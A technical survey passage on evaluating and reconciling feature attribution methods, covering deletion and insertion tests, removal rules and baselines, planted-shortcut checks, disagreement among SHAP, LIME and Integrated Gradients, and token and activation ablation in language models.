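Retraining hardly changes the ranking with this fill, so ROAD skips retraining. Scoring one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 65 minutes with ROAR. Without retraining, ROAD is a deletion test with a less conspicuous fill. Because it scores the original model, it also avoids the main objection to ROAR. However, agreement between tests does not rule out an error they share.

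Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found such an error in both tests. They blurred attribution maps before scoring them. Blurring uses neither the model nor the data, so it can't add information about what the model does. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had also reported that smoothing improved a method's ROAR result.

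A better score after blurring is sometimes deserved. Averaging repeated thermometer readings gives a better estimate without adding information, and blurring may do the same for a noisy map. A comparison of two random rankings is stronger evidence of a flaw in the test. On photographs of birds, Song and colleagues deleted half of each image, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle. Accuracy after retraining was 71% for scattered pixels and 28% for the rectangle, although neither ranking depended on a model. Any attribution that produces compact regions therefore has an advantage. This may account for some of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which, as Hooker and colleagues noticed, tend to delete whole objects while the other methods delete scattered pixels.

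### The right output from a different computation

Even with a well-chosen fill, the test does not show how the network produces its output. Zhang and McMillan (2025) show in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* that an attribution can score very well on insertion while the network reaches its prediction by a different internal route, which they call pathway rerouting.

EQO searches directly for the masks with the highest insertion score. A further check tests whether the network still works in the same way during the insertion test. It takes the original image and switches off channels in the last feature block, always choosing the one that lowers the predicted class's probability most, until that probability has halved. The insertion test is then repeated with those channels off. The ratio of the new insertion score to the old one, $\rho$, should be low if the test uses the same channels as the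 original prediction.

| Method | Insertion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 | $\rho$, VGG16 | $\rho$, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 0.453 | 0.563 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.480 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| EQO | 0.729 | 0.849 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| EQO with ClipGrad | 0.512 | 0.590 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

EQO gets by far the highest insertion scores, and they stay at about 80% of their original value when the channels that supported the original prediction are switched off. Switching off the same number of random channels hardly changed any method's score on VGG16, so the number of channels switched off doesn't explain the difference.

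The ratio alone doesn't prove rerouting, because it uses probabilities, which saturate. Suppose that, in a model with two classes, switching off the channels lowers the raw score by 4. An original image with a raw score of 4 falls from 98% to 50%. An optimised image with a raw score of 10 stays above 99%, even if it depends on the same channels just as much. Zhang and McMillan also have other evidence. On VGG16, the average squared difference from the original activations was 3.6 for EQO and 1.2 or less for the comparison methods they list. They also ran EQO on a black image and targeted each class in turn. In five convolutional networks, it produced the target prediction in 93% to 100% of the trials. The image contained no evidence for any class, so the masking must have created the pattern that the networks responded to.

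The correction, ClipGrad, blocks any step of the search that would move an internal activation further from its value on the original image. The strictest version lowers the black-image rate to 0.1% or less and still has a slightly higher insertion score than GradCAM.

EQO also had the worst deletion scores on ImageNet for both networks in the table, so a user who ran both tests would have had a warning. The ordinary methods had ratios below 0.46, which suggests that rerouting is mainly a problem for methods that optimise the test score. The evidence is weaker for transformers. When Zhang and McMillan switched off image patches instead of channels, the ratio was 0.45 for EQO and slightly higher for two established methods. They showed the exploit only with zero, blurred and single-colour fills, and suggested that a more realistic fill, such as ROAD's, may limit it.

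### Planting a known answer

All these tests lack a known correct answer. Dembinsky and colleagues, who grouped the evaluation measures from 362 publications into 41 families, name this as one of the field's main difficulties. A developer can create a known answer by planting a shortcut, an easy cue that the model learns to use. Yona and Greenfeld did something similar with their cut digits and paired photographs.

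Suppose a developer adds a small grey square to most of the "healthy" scans in a training set and to few of the others, then trains a network. The network may not learn to use the square, so the developer tests this by adding it to new tumour scans. If the prediction changes to "healthy" in 80% of them, the network relies on the square, and a correct attribution for those changed predictions should rank it near the top.

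The test also needs a second network, trained on scans where the square appears equally often in every class, so that adding the square should not change its predictions. If an attribution ranks the square first in 90% of scans for the first network and 85% for the second, the ranking mostly reflects how conspicuous the square is, as an edge detector's output would.

An artificial dataset from Hooker and colleagues shows why the developer must check the model as well as the data. Only four of its 16 features carry information about the label, but all 16 share a noise term. Hooker and colleagues treat a ranking that puts the 12 uninformative features first as the worst possible. Deleting features in this order quickly lowered accuracy without retraining, while ROAR showed no loss until all 12 were gone. They take this as evidence for ROAR, but a linear model fitted to such data gives weight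 to the 12 features because it can use them to cancel the noise in the other four. For example, suppose there are only two features, $x_1 = z + \eta$ and $x_2 = \eta$, where $z$ determines the label and $\eta$ is noise. The best model is $x_1 - x_2$. Although $x_2$ carries no information about the label, deleting it makes the model inaccurate because the noise in $x_1$ is no longer cancelled. The test without retraining therefore correctly detected which features the model used, while ROAR measured which features were needed to predict the label after retraining.

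Results from planted shortcuts transfer best to models with the same architecture and training, and to cues of similar size, shape and strength. A method that finds a grey square may still miss a faint change in texture across the whole scan, or two features that matter only in combination. In Niwarthana and colleagues' simulations, for example, the choice of path made a large difference only when the planted genetic variants interacted. The attribution method's settings also matter, since Integrated Gradients with a black baseline can't detect a black square.

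A failure is usually more informative than a success, because there is little reason to trust a method with weak cues if it misses a strong cue of the same kind that the network demonstrably uses. A method that finds the strong cue has passed only one easy case on a network trained for the test, and the deployed network may rely on something quite different.

### A procedure for testing a ranking

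1. Decide what deletion should mean before computing any scores. If the attribution has a baseline, run the test with that baseline as the fill and with others, and report the matching result separately, because it favours the attribution.

2. Use at least three different kinds of fill, such as the mean colour, a blurred copy and ROAD's neighbour average. If two attribution methods change places with the fill, report that the test can't separate them.

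3. Run both deletion and insertion, and publish the curves as well as the totals. A method that is excellent at insertion and poor at deletion, as EQO was, needs a closer look.

4. Compare the attribution with random rankings. If deleting 10% of the pixels lowers the output from 0.90 to 0.15, but a random 10% lowers it to 0.20, most of the fall comes from the damage to the image.

5. Make some of the random rankings as compact as the attribution map. Random rectangles are one option, and the map of an unrelated image is another. An edge filter is a useful extra control for photographs.

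6. Record a realism score at every step, such as the distance to the nearest training image. If a method's advantage appears only where the images are far from the training data, it is weak evidence about the original prediction.

7. Retrain the model only if the question is about the data. In that case, train another network on the masks alone, to see how much of the class their shape gives away.

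8. If the attribution method optimises the test score or something close to it, switch off the internal channels that supported the original prediction and repeat the insertion test. Report raw scores too, since probabilities can hide the loss.

9. Plant a shortcut that resembles the cue of most concern, confirm by adding and removing it that the model relies on it, and run the attribution on this model and on a control model that ignores it. Repeat with a weaker cue and a different colour or position to find out where the method stops working.

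## Finding out why two attributions disagree

When two methods rank the same features differently for the same prediction, an analyst can usually find the reason by matching the methods' assumptions one at a time until the rankings agree. A deletion test may score one method higher, but which one can depend on the fill value, and the test doesn't explain why the rankings differ.

### Disagreement in practice

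For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the raw values from different methods were not comparable. They judged disagreement by comparing the top features, their order and their signs.

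Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. Four of them compare the $k$ features to which each method gives the largest attributions in absolute value. Feature agreement is the share of these features that the two methods have in common. Rank agreement counts a common feature only if it has the same rank in both methods, sign agreement only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement only if it has both. The other two measures are the rank correlation and the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

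Suppose two methods give four features the attributions (0.5, −0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.2, −0.3, 0.05). With $k = 3$, feature agreement is 1, because both methods pick the same three features. The other three top-$k$ measures are all 1/3, because only the first of those three features has the same rank and sign under both methods. If the features are ranked by absolute value, the rank correlation is 0.8 and the methods order five of the six pairs alike. Reporting only feature agreement or rank correlation would hide that the methods give opposite signs to two of the top three features.

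"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compares attributions from LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on multiple cases. For a network that classifies news sentences, rank agreement among the top 11 words, meaning the fraction that two methods put in the same position, was mostly below 0.1.

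These numbers need to be compared with chance. On COMPAS, the top-$k$ measures used five of the seven features. Any two sets of five share at least three features, and random sets share 3.6 on average, so a feature agreement of 0.7 is no better than chance. The news sentences average about 44 words, so two random rankings would average a feature agreement of 0.25 and a rank agreement of about 0.02.

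Krishna and colleagues also found that, on COMPAS, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. This is expected, because the plain gradient and SmoothGrad give slopes, like the (2, 3) of the first loan model, while the other two give contributions, like that model's (2, 6). Part of the recorded disagreement is therefore between correct measurements of different quantities.

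In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in 7%. The most common reasons were a method's theory or publication date (33%), a better match with intuition (32%), and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). None of these reasons is evidence of why the explanations differed.

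According to the paper's summary, 86% of responses showed either arbitrary heuristics or no way to resolve disagreements. This figure comes from just the 14 participants who had encountered disagreement in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. (The paper gives the total number of participants as 24 in one place and 25 in another.) The study is good evidence that practitioners lacked an agreed procedure in 2022, but the percentage is imprecise.

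### One interaction, several correct answers

The model $f = x_1x_2^2$ outputs 1 at the input (1, 1). The table gives its attributions for three baselines, and the model outputs 0 at each of them.

| Method | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (½, 0) | Baseline (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Occlusion | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients | (1/3, 2/3) | (1/6, 5/6) | (0, 1) |
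| Shapley value | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/4, 3/4) | (0, 1) |
| Size of the interaction | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The interaction in the last row is the part of the change in output that occurs only when both features move away from the baseline $x'$:

$$\Delta = f(1,1) - f(1,x'_2) - f(x'_1,1) + f(x'_1,x'_2).$$

With baseline (0, 0), neither feature can raise the output alone, so the whole change of 1 is interaction. Occlusion starts from the complete input, where removing either feature destroys the interaction, so it assigns 1 to each feature, for a total of 2. The Shapley calculation averages over the two orders in which the features can be added. The feature added second is credited with the whole interaction, so each feature's average is 1/2.

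Integrated Gradients divides the interaction according to how steeply the output rises with each feature along the path. At the point $(t, t)$ the slopes are $t^2$ and $2t^2$, which average 1/3 and 2/3 over the path. For $x_1^a x_2^b$, the attributions are $a/(a+b)$ and $b/(a+b)$, so $x_1x_2^9$ gives (0.1, 0.9). The Shapley values would still be (1/2, 1/2), because the Shapley calculation evaluates the model only where each feature is 0 or 1, and the exponent makes no difference there.

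The gradient values of 1 and 2 are rates of change, not shares of a total. Raising $x_1$ by 1% from the input raises the output by about 1%, and raising $x_2$ by 1% raises it by about 2%.

With baseline (1, 0), $x_1$ already has its final value, and the output changes only because $x_2$ does. There is no interaction to divide, so the three baseline methods agree. With the intermediate baseline (1/2, 0), half of the change is interaction, and the gap between occlusion and the Shapley value for $x_1$ is 1/4 instead of 1/2.

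Their agreement at (1, 0) doesn't make it the best baseline, because it hides the model's dependence on $x_1$.

### Neighbourhoods, masking and interactions

Two frameworks generalise this example. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) describes one by Han and colleagues, which treats the methods Krishna and colleagues compared as local function approximations. Each method approximates the model with a simpler function over some set of inputs, and the methods differ in which inputs they use and how they measure the fit.

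Suppose we approximate the model $x_1x_2^2$ with a linear function whose slopes are as close as possible, in squared error, to the model's gradients over a chosen set of inputs. The best slopes are the average gradient over those inputs. If the only input is (1, 1), this is the plain gradient, (1, 2). Over the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), it is (1/3, 2/3), as in Integrated Gradients. LIME and KernelSHAP instead fit the model's outputs on masked inputs. With baseline (0, 0) and equal weights on the four possible masks, the best linear fit has slopes (1/2, 1/2).

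Even the size of the neighbourhood can reverse a ranking. If SmoothGrad adds independent normal noise with standard deviation $s$ to both features, the average gradient is $(1 + s^2, 2)$. This is (1.25, 2) for $s = 0.5$ but (3.25, 2) for $s = 1.5$, so $x_1$ moves from second to first. Two analysts who both use SmoothGrad, but with different values of $s$, could therefore disagree about the most important feature without either making a mistake.

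The other framework, which Fumagalli and colleagues published in 2025, separates disagreement caused by masking, their term for the removal rule, from disagreement caused by how a method treats interactions between features. A pure effect measures what happens when a feature is added to the empty set, so it excludes interactions. A full effect measures what happens when the feature is removed from the complete input, as in occlusion, so it includes every interaction that involves the feature. The Shapley value includes these interactions partially.

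*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) uses this framework to prove that two attributions with the same masking can differ only because of interactions. An interaction among $m$ features has weight 0 in a pure effect, $1/m$ in a Shapley value and 1 in a full effect. In the example with baseline (0, 0), these weights give $x_1$ attributions of 0, 1/2 and 1. If two attributions treat interactions the same way but one uses marginal masking and the other conditional masking, the difference comes from dependence between the features.

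They illustrate both sources with the model

$$f = 3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4.$$

Here $x_1$ is normally distributed around zero, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and $x_4$ is normally distributed around the value of $x_3$ with variance 1. The pure marginal effect of $x_1$ is zero because its effects at $x_2 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$ cancel, but its full effect is $3x_1x_2$. The pure effect of $x_4$ is $2x_4$ under marginal masking. Conditional masking adds the expected value of $x_3$ given $x_4$, because $x_3$ is more likely to be 1 when $x_4$ is high. At $x_4 = 1$, the pure effect is 2 under marginal masking and about 2.76 under conditional masking.

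GRANITE removes such differences by dividing the data into regions, much as a decision tree does, and explaining each case relative to its own region. Among cases with $x_2 = 1$, the pure and full effects of $x_1$ are both $3x_1$. Splitting on $x_3$ likewise removes the difference between marginal and conditional masking for $x_4$.

But the split also changes what each case is compared with. Among cases with $x_3 = 1$, the average of $x_4$ is 1, so a case with $x_4 = 1$ now gets 0 for that feature under both rules, instead of 2 or 2.76. The feature $x_3$ also gets 0, because it no longer varies. The attributions now agree and are useful for comparing a case with similar ones, but they no longer show how it compares with the whole population.

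The framework also doesn't fully cover Integrated Gradients, which uses gradients at points partway between the baseline and the input, where masking never evaluates the model. This is why Integrated Gradients and occlusion disagree about the model $h$ in the section on unrealistic inputs, even though $h$ has no interaction at the four combinations of 0 and 1.

### The removal rule in flood detection

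Versions of a single method can disagree just as severely. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, tested different versions of occlusion on a network that marks flooded areas in satellite radar images. They replaced one patch at a time and measured how the predicted probability of water changed in the rest of the area the network had marked as water. A positive score means the original patch supported the water prediction elsewhere, and a negative score means it interfered.

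They compared five replacement rules:

- the lowest value in the image channel
- the average value of the background
- a random value based on the patch's surroundings
- a patch from another image
- the patch's own pixels in random order.

Water is dark in radar images, so a patch filled with the lowest value resembles water in the network's input. Filling patches this way therefore adds evidence as well as removing it. This gave mostly positive scores everywhere, with higher scores for the background than for water. Shuffling a patch's pixels keeps its brightness but destroys its shape, so this method mainly highlighted the boundaries between water and land.

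The choice of rule could reverse the signs. With the same network and the same group of wide-river images, the background average gave positive scores to water and negative scores to the background, whereas shuffling did the opposite. A report that the network "relies on water" in these scenes would therefore be true only under the background average.

Schlegel and Hänsch found that the random-value and patch-substitution rules, when averaged over several draws, gave maps similar to those from the background average. They explain that most of the data is background, so most random replacements are background too. Agreement among these three rules is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated methods.

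Patch size also affected the scores. Smaller patches had smaller scores because they changed less of the image. A large square over a narrow river covered both water and land, so its score combined the contributions of both. Superpixels reduced this problem by following the river's outline.

Schlegel and Hänsch then ran a deletion test and found that no rule was generally more faithful. They first used random noise as the fill, but the network classified the noise as water, so they instead replaced water with the image's average background and background with its average water. For water, this fill is nearly the same as the background-average rule, so the test may favour that rule.

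The study covers one network and one dataset, and some of its findings depend on how Schlegel and Hänsch grouped the images. They formed five groups partly from the relevance scores under the background-average rule, so it isn't surprising that these scores differ between groups. The sign reversal between rules is more convincing because it occurs within the same group.

### Changing one choice at a time

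When two analysts get different attributions for the same model and input, they can use the following procedure to find out why. After each step, they should recompute both attributions and record which ranks and signs still differ.

1. Explain the same output in the same units. Both attributions should use either the raw score or the probability, for the same class. If one is a plain gradient, multiply it by $x - x'$ before comparing it with a method that divides up a change in output.

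2. Use the same features. If one attribution has pixels and the other has patches, adding up the pixel values isn't always enough. With $x_1x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1) and a zero baseline, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3. If the first two are merged into one feature before the calculation, the pair gets 1/2 instead of 2/3. Shapley values therefore need a new calculation on the merged features.

3. Use the same baseline. The output at the baseline is a quick check, since two complete attributions with different totals must be explaining different changes. Equal totals don't prove that the baselines match, as the three baselines for $x_1x_2^2$ show.

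4. Use the same removal rule. If marginal and conditional removal give different results, compare their value functions for individual sets of kept features. The sets where they differ most show which correlations are responsible. The user's question should then decide between the rules.

5. Increase the sampling budget, and repeat each method with several random seeds. If two runs of one method differ as much as the two methods do, there may be no real disagreement. With few features, exact calculation is possible. Krishna and colleagues evaluated all 128 subsets of the seven COMPAS features.

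6. Measure the interactions between the features that still differ. For a pair, calculate $v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) + v(\emptyset)$, where $v$ is the value function from the previous steps. If the result is large, report it as a joint contribution as well as showing how each method divides it. For $x_1x_2^2$ with baseline (0, 0), "nothing from either feature alone, 1 from both together" is clearer than any of the divisions. If the pairs explain little, larger groups may interact.

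If a difference remains after these steps and one of the methods is Integrated Gradients, the model may behave unexpectedly along the path from the baseline to the input. If one of the methods modifies the backward pass, the next check is a weight randomization test.

Suppose one analyst explains $x_1x_2^2$ at (1, 1) by occlusion with baseline (0, 0) and gets (1, 1). A second analyst estimates Shapley values from 20 random orders with baseline (½, 0), and $x_1$ comes second in only eight of them. The table shows how the second attribution changes as the analysts follow the procedure.

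| Change to the second attribution | Result | What still differs from (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.20, 0.80) | Ranking and size |
| Baseline changed to (0, 0) | (0.40, 0.60) | Ranking and size |
| All orders used | (0.50, 0.50) | Size |

The baseline and the small sample caused the disagreement about which feature matters more. Only the difference in size comes from the treatment of interactions, and no amount of sampling will remove it. How far each step moves the numbers depends on the order of the steps, so the analysts shouldn't read too much into it. If they had used all feature orders first, the attribution for $x_1$ would have risen by 0.05 for the larger sample and 0.25 for the new baseline, instead of 0.10 and 0.20.

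### When the models differ

Two teams' attributions can also disagree because the teams trained different models on the same data. In the example of the two heat sensors, a model that uses only the first sensor makes the same predictions as a model that uses only the second, but their marginal attributions differ, and each is correct for its own model. To find out whether the method or the model causes a disagreement, the teams can run both methods on both models and compare the four results.

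Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets and compared their SHAP values on test cases where all five predicted the same class. In 76.8% of the comparisons, at least one of the top three features differed, and in 8.0% the models had no top-three feature in common. Rank correlations averaged 0.68 between tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and logistic regression.

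The difference could affect an audit. A boosted tree model and a logistic regression agreed on the income class of 200 people in a census dataset, but sex was consistently among the top three features only for the logistic regression.

The 76.8% figure is less alarming than it sounds, partly because it includes cases where two nearly tied features swap third and fourth place. The models also counted as equivalent if they predicted the same class for the case being explained, even if one gave a probability of 51% and the other 99%. In that example, the changes their attributions have to explain are probably very different.

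The type of model probably also doesn't explain the whole gap between trees and logistic regression. Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, so these comparisons changed the estimator as well as the model. With LIME for both, on five datasets, the gap in average correlation was 0.08, compared with 0.26 for SHAP. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's linear approximation, but using the same estimator for both models may be part of the reason.

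A further experiment compared boosted tree models trained with different seeds, to rule out randomness in training. Their attributions had a correlation of exactly 1, but XGBoost uses every row and column for each tree by default, so the seed probably changed nothing and the models were identical. Attributions from neural networks of the same type had a rank correlation below 0.5 in 34% of comparisons, not far below the 40% to 49% for models of different types. The study shows that models can make the same prediction but have different attributions, but the evidence for its claim about the cause is weaker.

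### Is a stable ranking of correlated features impossible?

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that this problem has no perfect solution when features are correlated. They define three properties of a ranking of features by overall importance. A ranking is faithful to a model if it follows the order of that model's attributions. It is stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce. It is complete if it ranks every pair without ties. This meaning of "complete" is unrelated to attributions adding up to a change in output.

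The theorem assumes that, for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that gives the first feature more importance and another that gives the second more. In the proof, a complete ranking must place one of the two features above the other, say $x_1$ above $x_2$. If the ranking is also stable, it keeps this order for every model, so it is unfaithful to the model in which $x_2$ is more important.

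This proof is valid, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption, which is plausible when two features are interchangeable, such as two readings of the same quantity. Gradient boosting can even exaggerate small differences between them, because once a tree has used one feature, the other has less left to explain. For a correlation of 0.9, the theory predicts that the first feature will be used 5.3 times as often as the other, although the ratio was only about 2.0 in simulations with one-split trees. Random forests train each tree separately, so the imbalance shrinks as they add trees.

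Caraker and colleagues also claim, too broadly, that any correlation makes such reversals inevitable if the training procedure is random and treats features symmetrically. The argument also requires the features to have similar relationships with the outcome, as an earlier theorem in the paper correctly assumes. Suppose the outcome is exactly $x_1$, and $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.5 with $x_1$. Least squares on random resamples of the data treats the two features symmetrically, but the ranking never reverses because the coefficients are (1, 0) every time, provided each resample contains enough distinct cases.

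Conditional removal doesn't always eliminate the disagreement. In the earlier 90% example, it gives (0.3, 0.2) for the model that reads only the first feature and would give (0.2, 0.3) for one that reads only the second, so the ranking of the features still reverses between the models. The two features get equal attributions only when their values always agree.

How much the theorem matters in practice depends on the question. An auditor examining one deployed model needs a ranking that is faithful to that model and doesn't need it to fit models nobody uses. A scientist who wants to know which measurements predict a disease does need stability, and should give up ranking every pair of measurements.

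Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging attributions over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie when the average difference is small relative to its error. If the attributions of two features differ by $\Delta$ on average, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between models, they suggest using at least $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models. When $\sigma = 3\Delta$, this is 25 models, which leaves about a 5% chance of ranking the two features in the wrong order if the average is normally distributed. The required number grows without limit as $\Delta$ approaches zero, so a tie is then the only sensible result.

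### Agreement is not correctness

Averaging attributions makes sense for repeated runs of the same method, where the differences are random errors, but an average over methods that measure different quantities doesn't measure any of those quantities. For $x_1x_2^2$ with baseline (0, 0), the average of occlusion, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value is about (0.61, 0.72). This adds up to 1.33, although the output changed by only 1, and adding a fourth method would change the numbers again.

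Schwarzschild and colleagues instead train the model so that methods agree more. They add a penalty to the usual loss when the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients are poorly correlated, and a weight sets the trade-off between agreement and accuracy. On a housing dataset, the share of feature pairs that these two methods ordered alike rose from 87% to 96% on new data. Agreement also rose between methods that were not part of the penalty, for example from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME. On another dataset, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

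They expect the penalty to make the model closer to linear, because the gradient at the input then matches the average gradient along the path. But they leave out the factor $x - x'$ in Integrated Gradients, which can make the two methods disagree even on a linear model. For the first loan model with the average customer as the baseline, the gradient is (2, 3) and Integrated Gradients gives (−4, −3).

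A developer may reasonably accept a small loss of accuracy for a simpler model whose attributions vary less between methods. But as with training on masked inputs, the attributions then describe the new model, not the original. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between methods doesn't by itself make a model more interpretable, and suggest using agreement as a sanity check.

Agreement between methods is limited even as a sanity check, because the methods can share a mistaken assumption. With a black baseline, for example, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value all miss the evidence in a black cat's fur. Changing the baseline would expose this error, but adding more methods with the same baseline, or training the network for greater consensus, would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

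## Language models: removing tokens and internal activations

Text has no baseline as obvious as a black image, which is at least a picture that could be given to a network. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up an embedding for each one. Attributing an output to the tokens requires deciding how to represent the text with one of them missing.

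### Ways to remove a token

A vector of zeros isn't the embedding of any token, and there is no particular reason to expect a model to treat it as neutral. Deleting a token leaves real text, but it shifts every later token one position earlier and can change the meaning. Deleting "not" from "The film was not good", for example, leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. Integrated Gradients also evaluates the model at points between embeddings, and a point halfway between the embeddings of "good" and "bad" corresponds to no word.

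| Rule for removing "not" | What the model receives | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "The film was good" | The shorter text means the same, with less information |
| Mask or padding token | A placeholder in fourth place | The model has learned to read the placeholder as an unknown or empty word |
| Zero embedding | A vector of zeros in fourth place | Zeros carry no information |
| Attention masking | All five tokens, but the others can't read "not" | The model copes with a position it can't read |
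| Resampled text | "The film was very good", "The film was really good" and so on | The words that a second model finds likely are fair substitutes |

Resampling is a form of conditional removal, and it may even put "not" back.

The rule for removing a word can change which word ranks first. Suppose a sentiment model gives "not bad" a score of 1, "bad" alone −2 and "not" alone −0.5. Deleting each word in turn gives "not" an attribution of 1 − (−2) = 3 and "bad" an attribution of 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5. Suppose that replacing "not" with a placeholder instead gives a score of −1, and replacing "bad" gives −1.5. The attributions are then 2 for "not" and 2.5 for "bad", so "bad" ranks first.

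### How text classifiers cope with missing tokens

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared these rules (with the mask token as the placeholder) on BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models that researchers often adapted for classification at the time. The two tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another and judging the sentiment of film reviews. For each task, they trained ten copies of each model, removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens, and measured accuracy. Because every rule removed the same tokens, any difference in accuracy came from the rule.

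Attention masking and the mask token gave the highest accuracy, and the next best rule was up to 5.5 points behind. Zero embeddings were up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token, and resampling was regularly more than 10 points behind the best rule. Hase and colleagues interpret low accuracy as a sign that the inputs are unfamiliar to the model. This is doubtful for resampling, which produces the most natural text. A likelier reason is that the new words change the text's meaning, so the model may classify the new text correctly but be scored against a label that no longer fits.

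They also argue that unfamiliar inputs matter because people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from data. When a trained model loses confidence after a replacement, the replacement certainly caused the loss, but the loss may not reflect that learning. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then explains its predictions by comparing each word's score with the score of the mask token, which never appeared in the classifier's training data. If two training runs that differ only in random seed both give "superb" a probability of 0.95, but one gives the mask token 0.5 and the other 0.9, the word's importance is 0.45 in the first run and 0.05 in the second.

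Their remedy is to add a copy of every training example with most of its tokens removed. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on incomplete inputs and almost eliminated the differences between the removal rules they retested. As with images, the attribution then describes a differently trained model. Because the incomplete copies keep their original labels, the model also learns something close to the quantity that conditional removal estimates.

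The extra training also changed the evaluation scores. For the sentence-pair task, Hase and colleagues searched random subsets of tokens for one that would preserve the model's confidence on its own. With ordinary training, the model was 1.5 points more confident on the best subsets than on the full text, but with the extra training it was 15.4 points less confident. Unfamiliar inputs had made it easy to find a few tokens that seemed to account for the whole prediction. Hase and colleagues recommend a more efficient search that got the best scores overall, but it optimises the test score directly, so it shares EQO's weakness.

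### Attributing a whole answer to its context

The models in current chatbots write text from left to right, and most have no mask token. That leaves deletion, attention masking and resampling, and the BERT results don't establish which works best for these models. Chatbot models also produce whole answers instead of a single label. If removing a document from the prompt changes the answer, the two answers can't be subtracted to give a score. One solution is to measure how likely the model is to write the original answer with and without the document.

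For example, suppose the model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 with the document, and 0.9, 0.8 and 0.05 without it. Removing the document lowers the answer's log probability by $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, and the whole drop comes from the third token. The document therefore supports only one detail of the answer, which can't be seen from the total alone.

Long prompts often contain the same fact in two documents. Deleting one document at a time then misses the importance of both, as occlusion does with the inputs of $\max(x_1, x_2)$, so it helps to delete both together too.

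### Replacing an internal activation

Researchers also attribute outputs to parts of the model itself. A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, consists mainly of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. Ablating a component means replacing its activation, the vector it computes, while the rest of the model runs as normal. The replacement may be zero, the component's mean activation over many prompts, or its activation on another prompt.

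Suppose an output is the sum of two activations, $a + b$. Across prompts, $a$ is 8 or 10 equally often and $b$ is −4 or 4 equally often. On the prompt being explained, $a$ is 10 and $b$ is 4.

| Replacement | Drop from replacing $a$ | Drop from replacing $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10 | 4 |
| Mean (9 and 0) | 1 | 4 |
| Value on another prompt (8 and −4) | 2 | 8 |

Under zero replacement $a$ matters more, and under the other two $b$ does. Zero replacement measures everything a component adds, including the part that is the same for every prompt. Mean replacement measures only how what the component adds on this prompt differs from its average. Both rankings are correct, as with the two baselines for the refused loan applicant.

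### Noise or another real prompt

Activation patching uses three runs. A researcher stores the activations from a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", then runs a corrupted prompt that lacks the key information. The third run repeats the corrupted prompt with one component's clean activation restored. If "Paris" becomes likely again, that component carried relevant information.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways to corrupt a prompt: adding strong random noise to the embeddings of "Eiffel Tower" and replacing those words with "Colosseum". On GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the MLP layers around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak from replacing the words. An analyst who used noise would have much stronger reason to conclude that the model recalls the fact in those layers.

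Their second test suggests why. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the smaller GPT-2 predicts "Mary". Earlier work had found several "name mover" heads that copy the name they attend to. On clean prompts, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda swapped one name for the other, the heads worked as before with the roles reversed. When they added noise instead, the heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that steer the name movers brought back about half of the model's preference for the correct name after noise, and all of it after a swap. Noise had apparently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the name. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. Noise also doesn't always exaggerate the peaks, since swapping tokens gave sharper ones on some arithmetic tasks.

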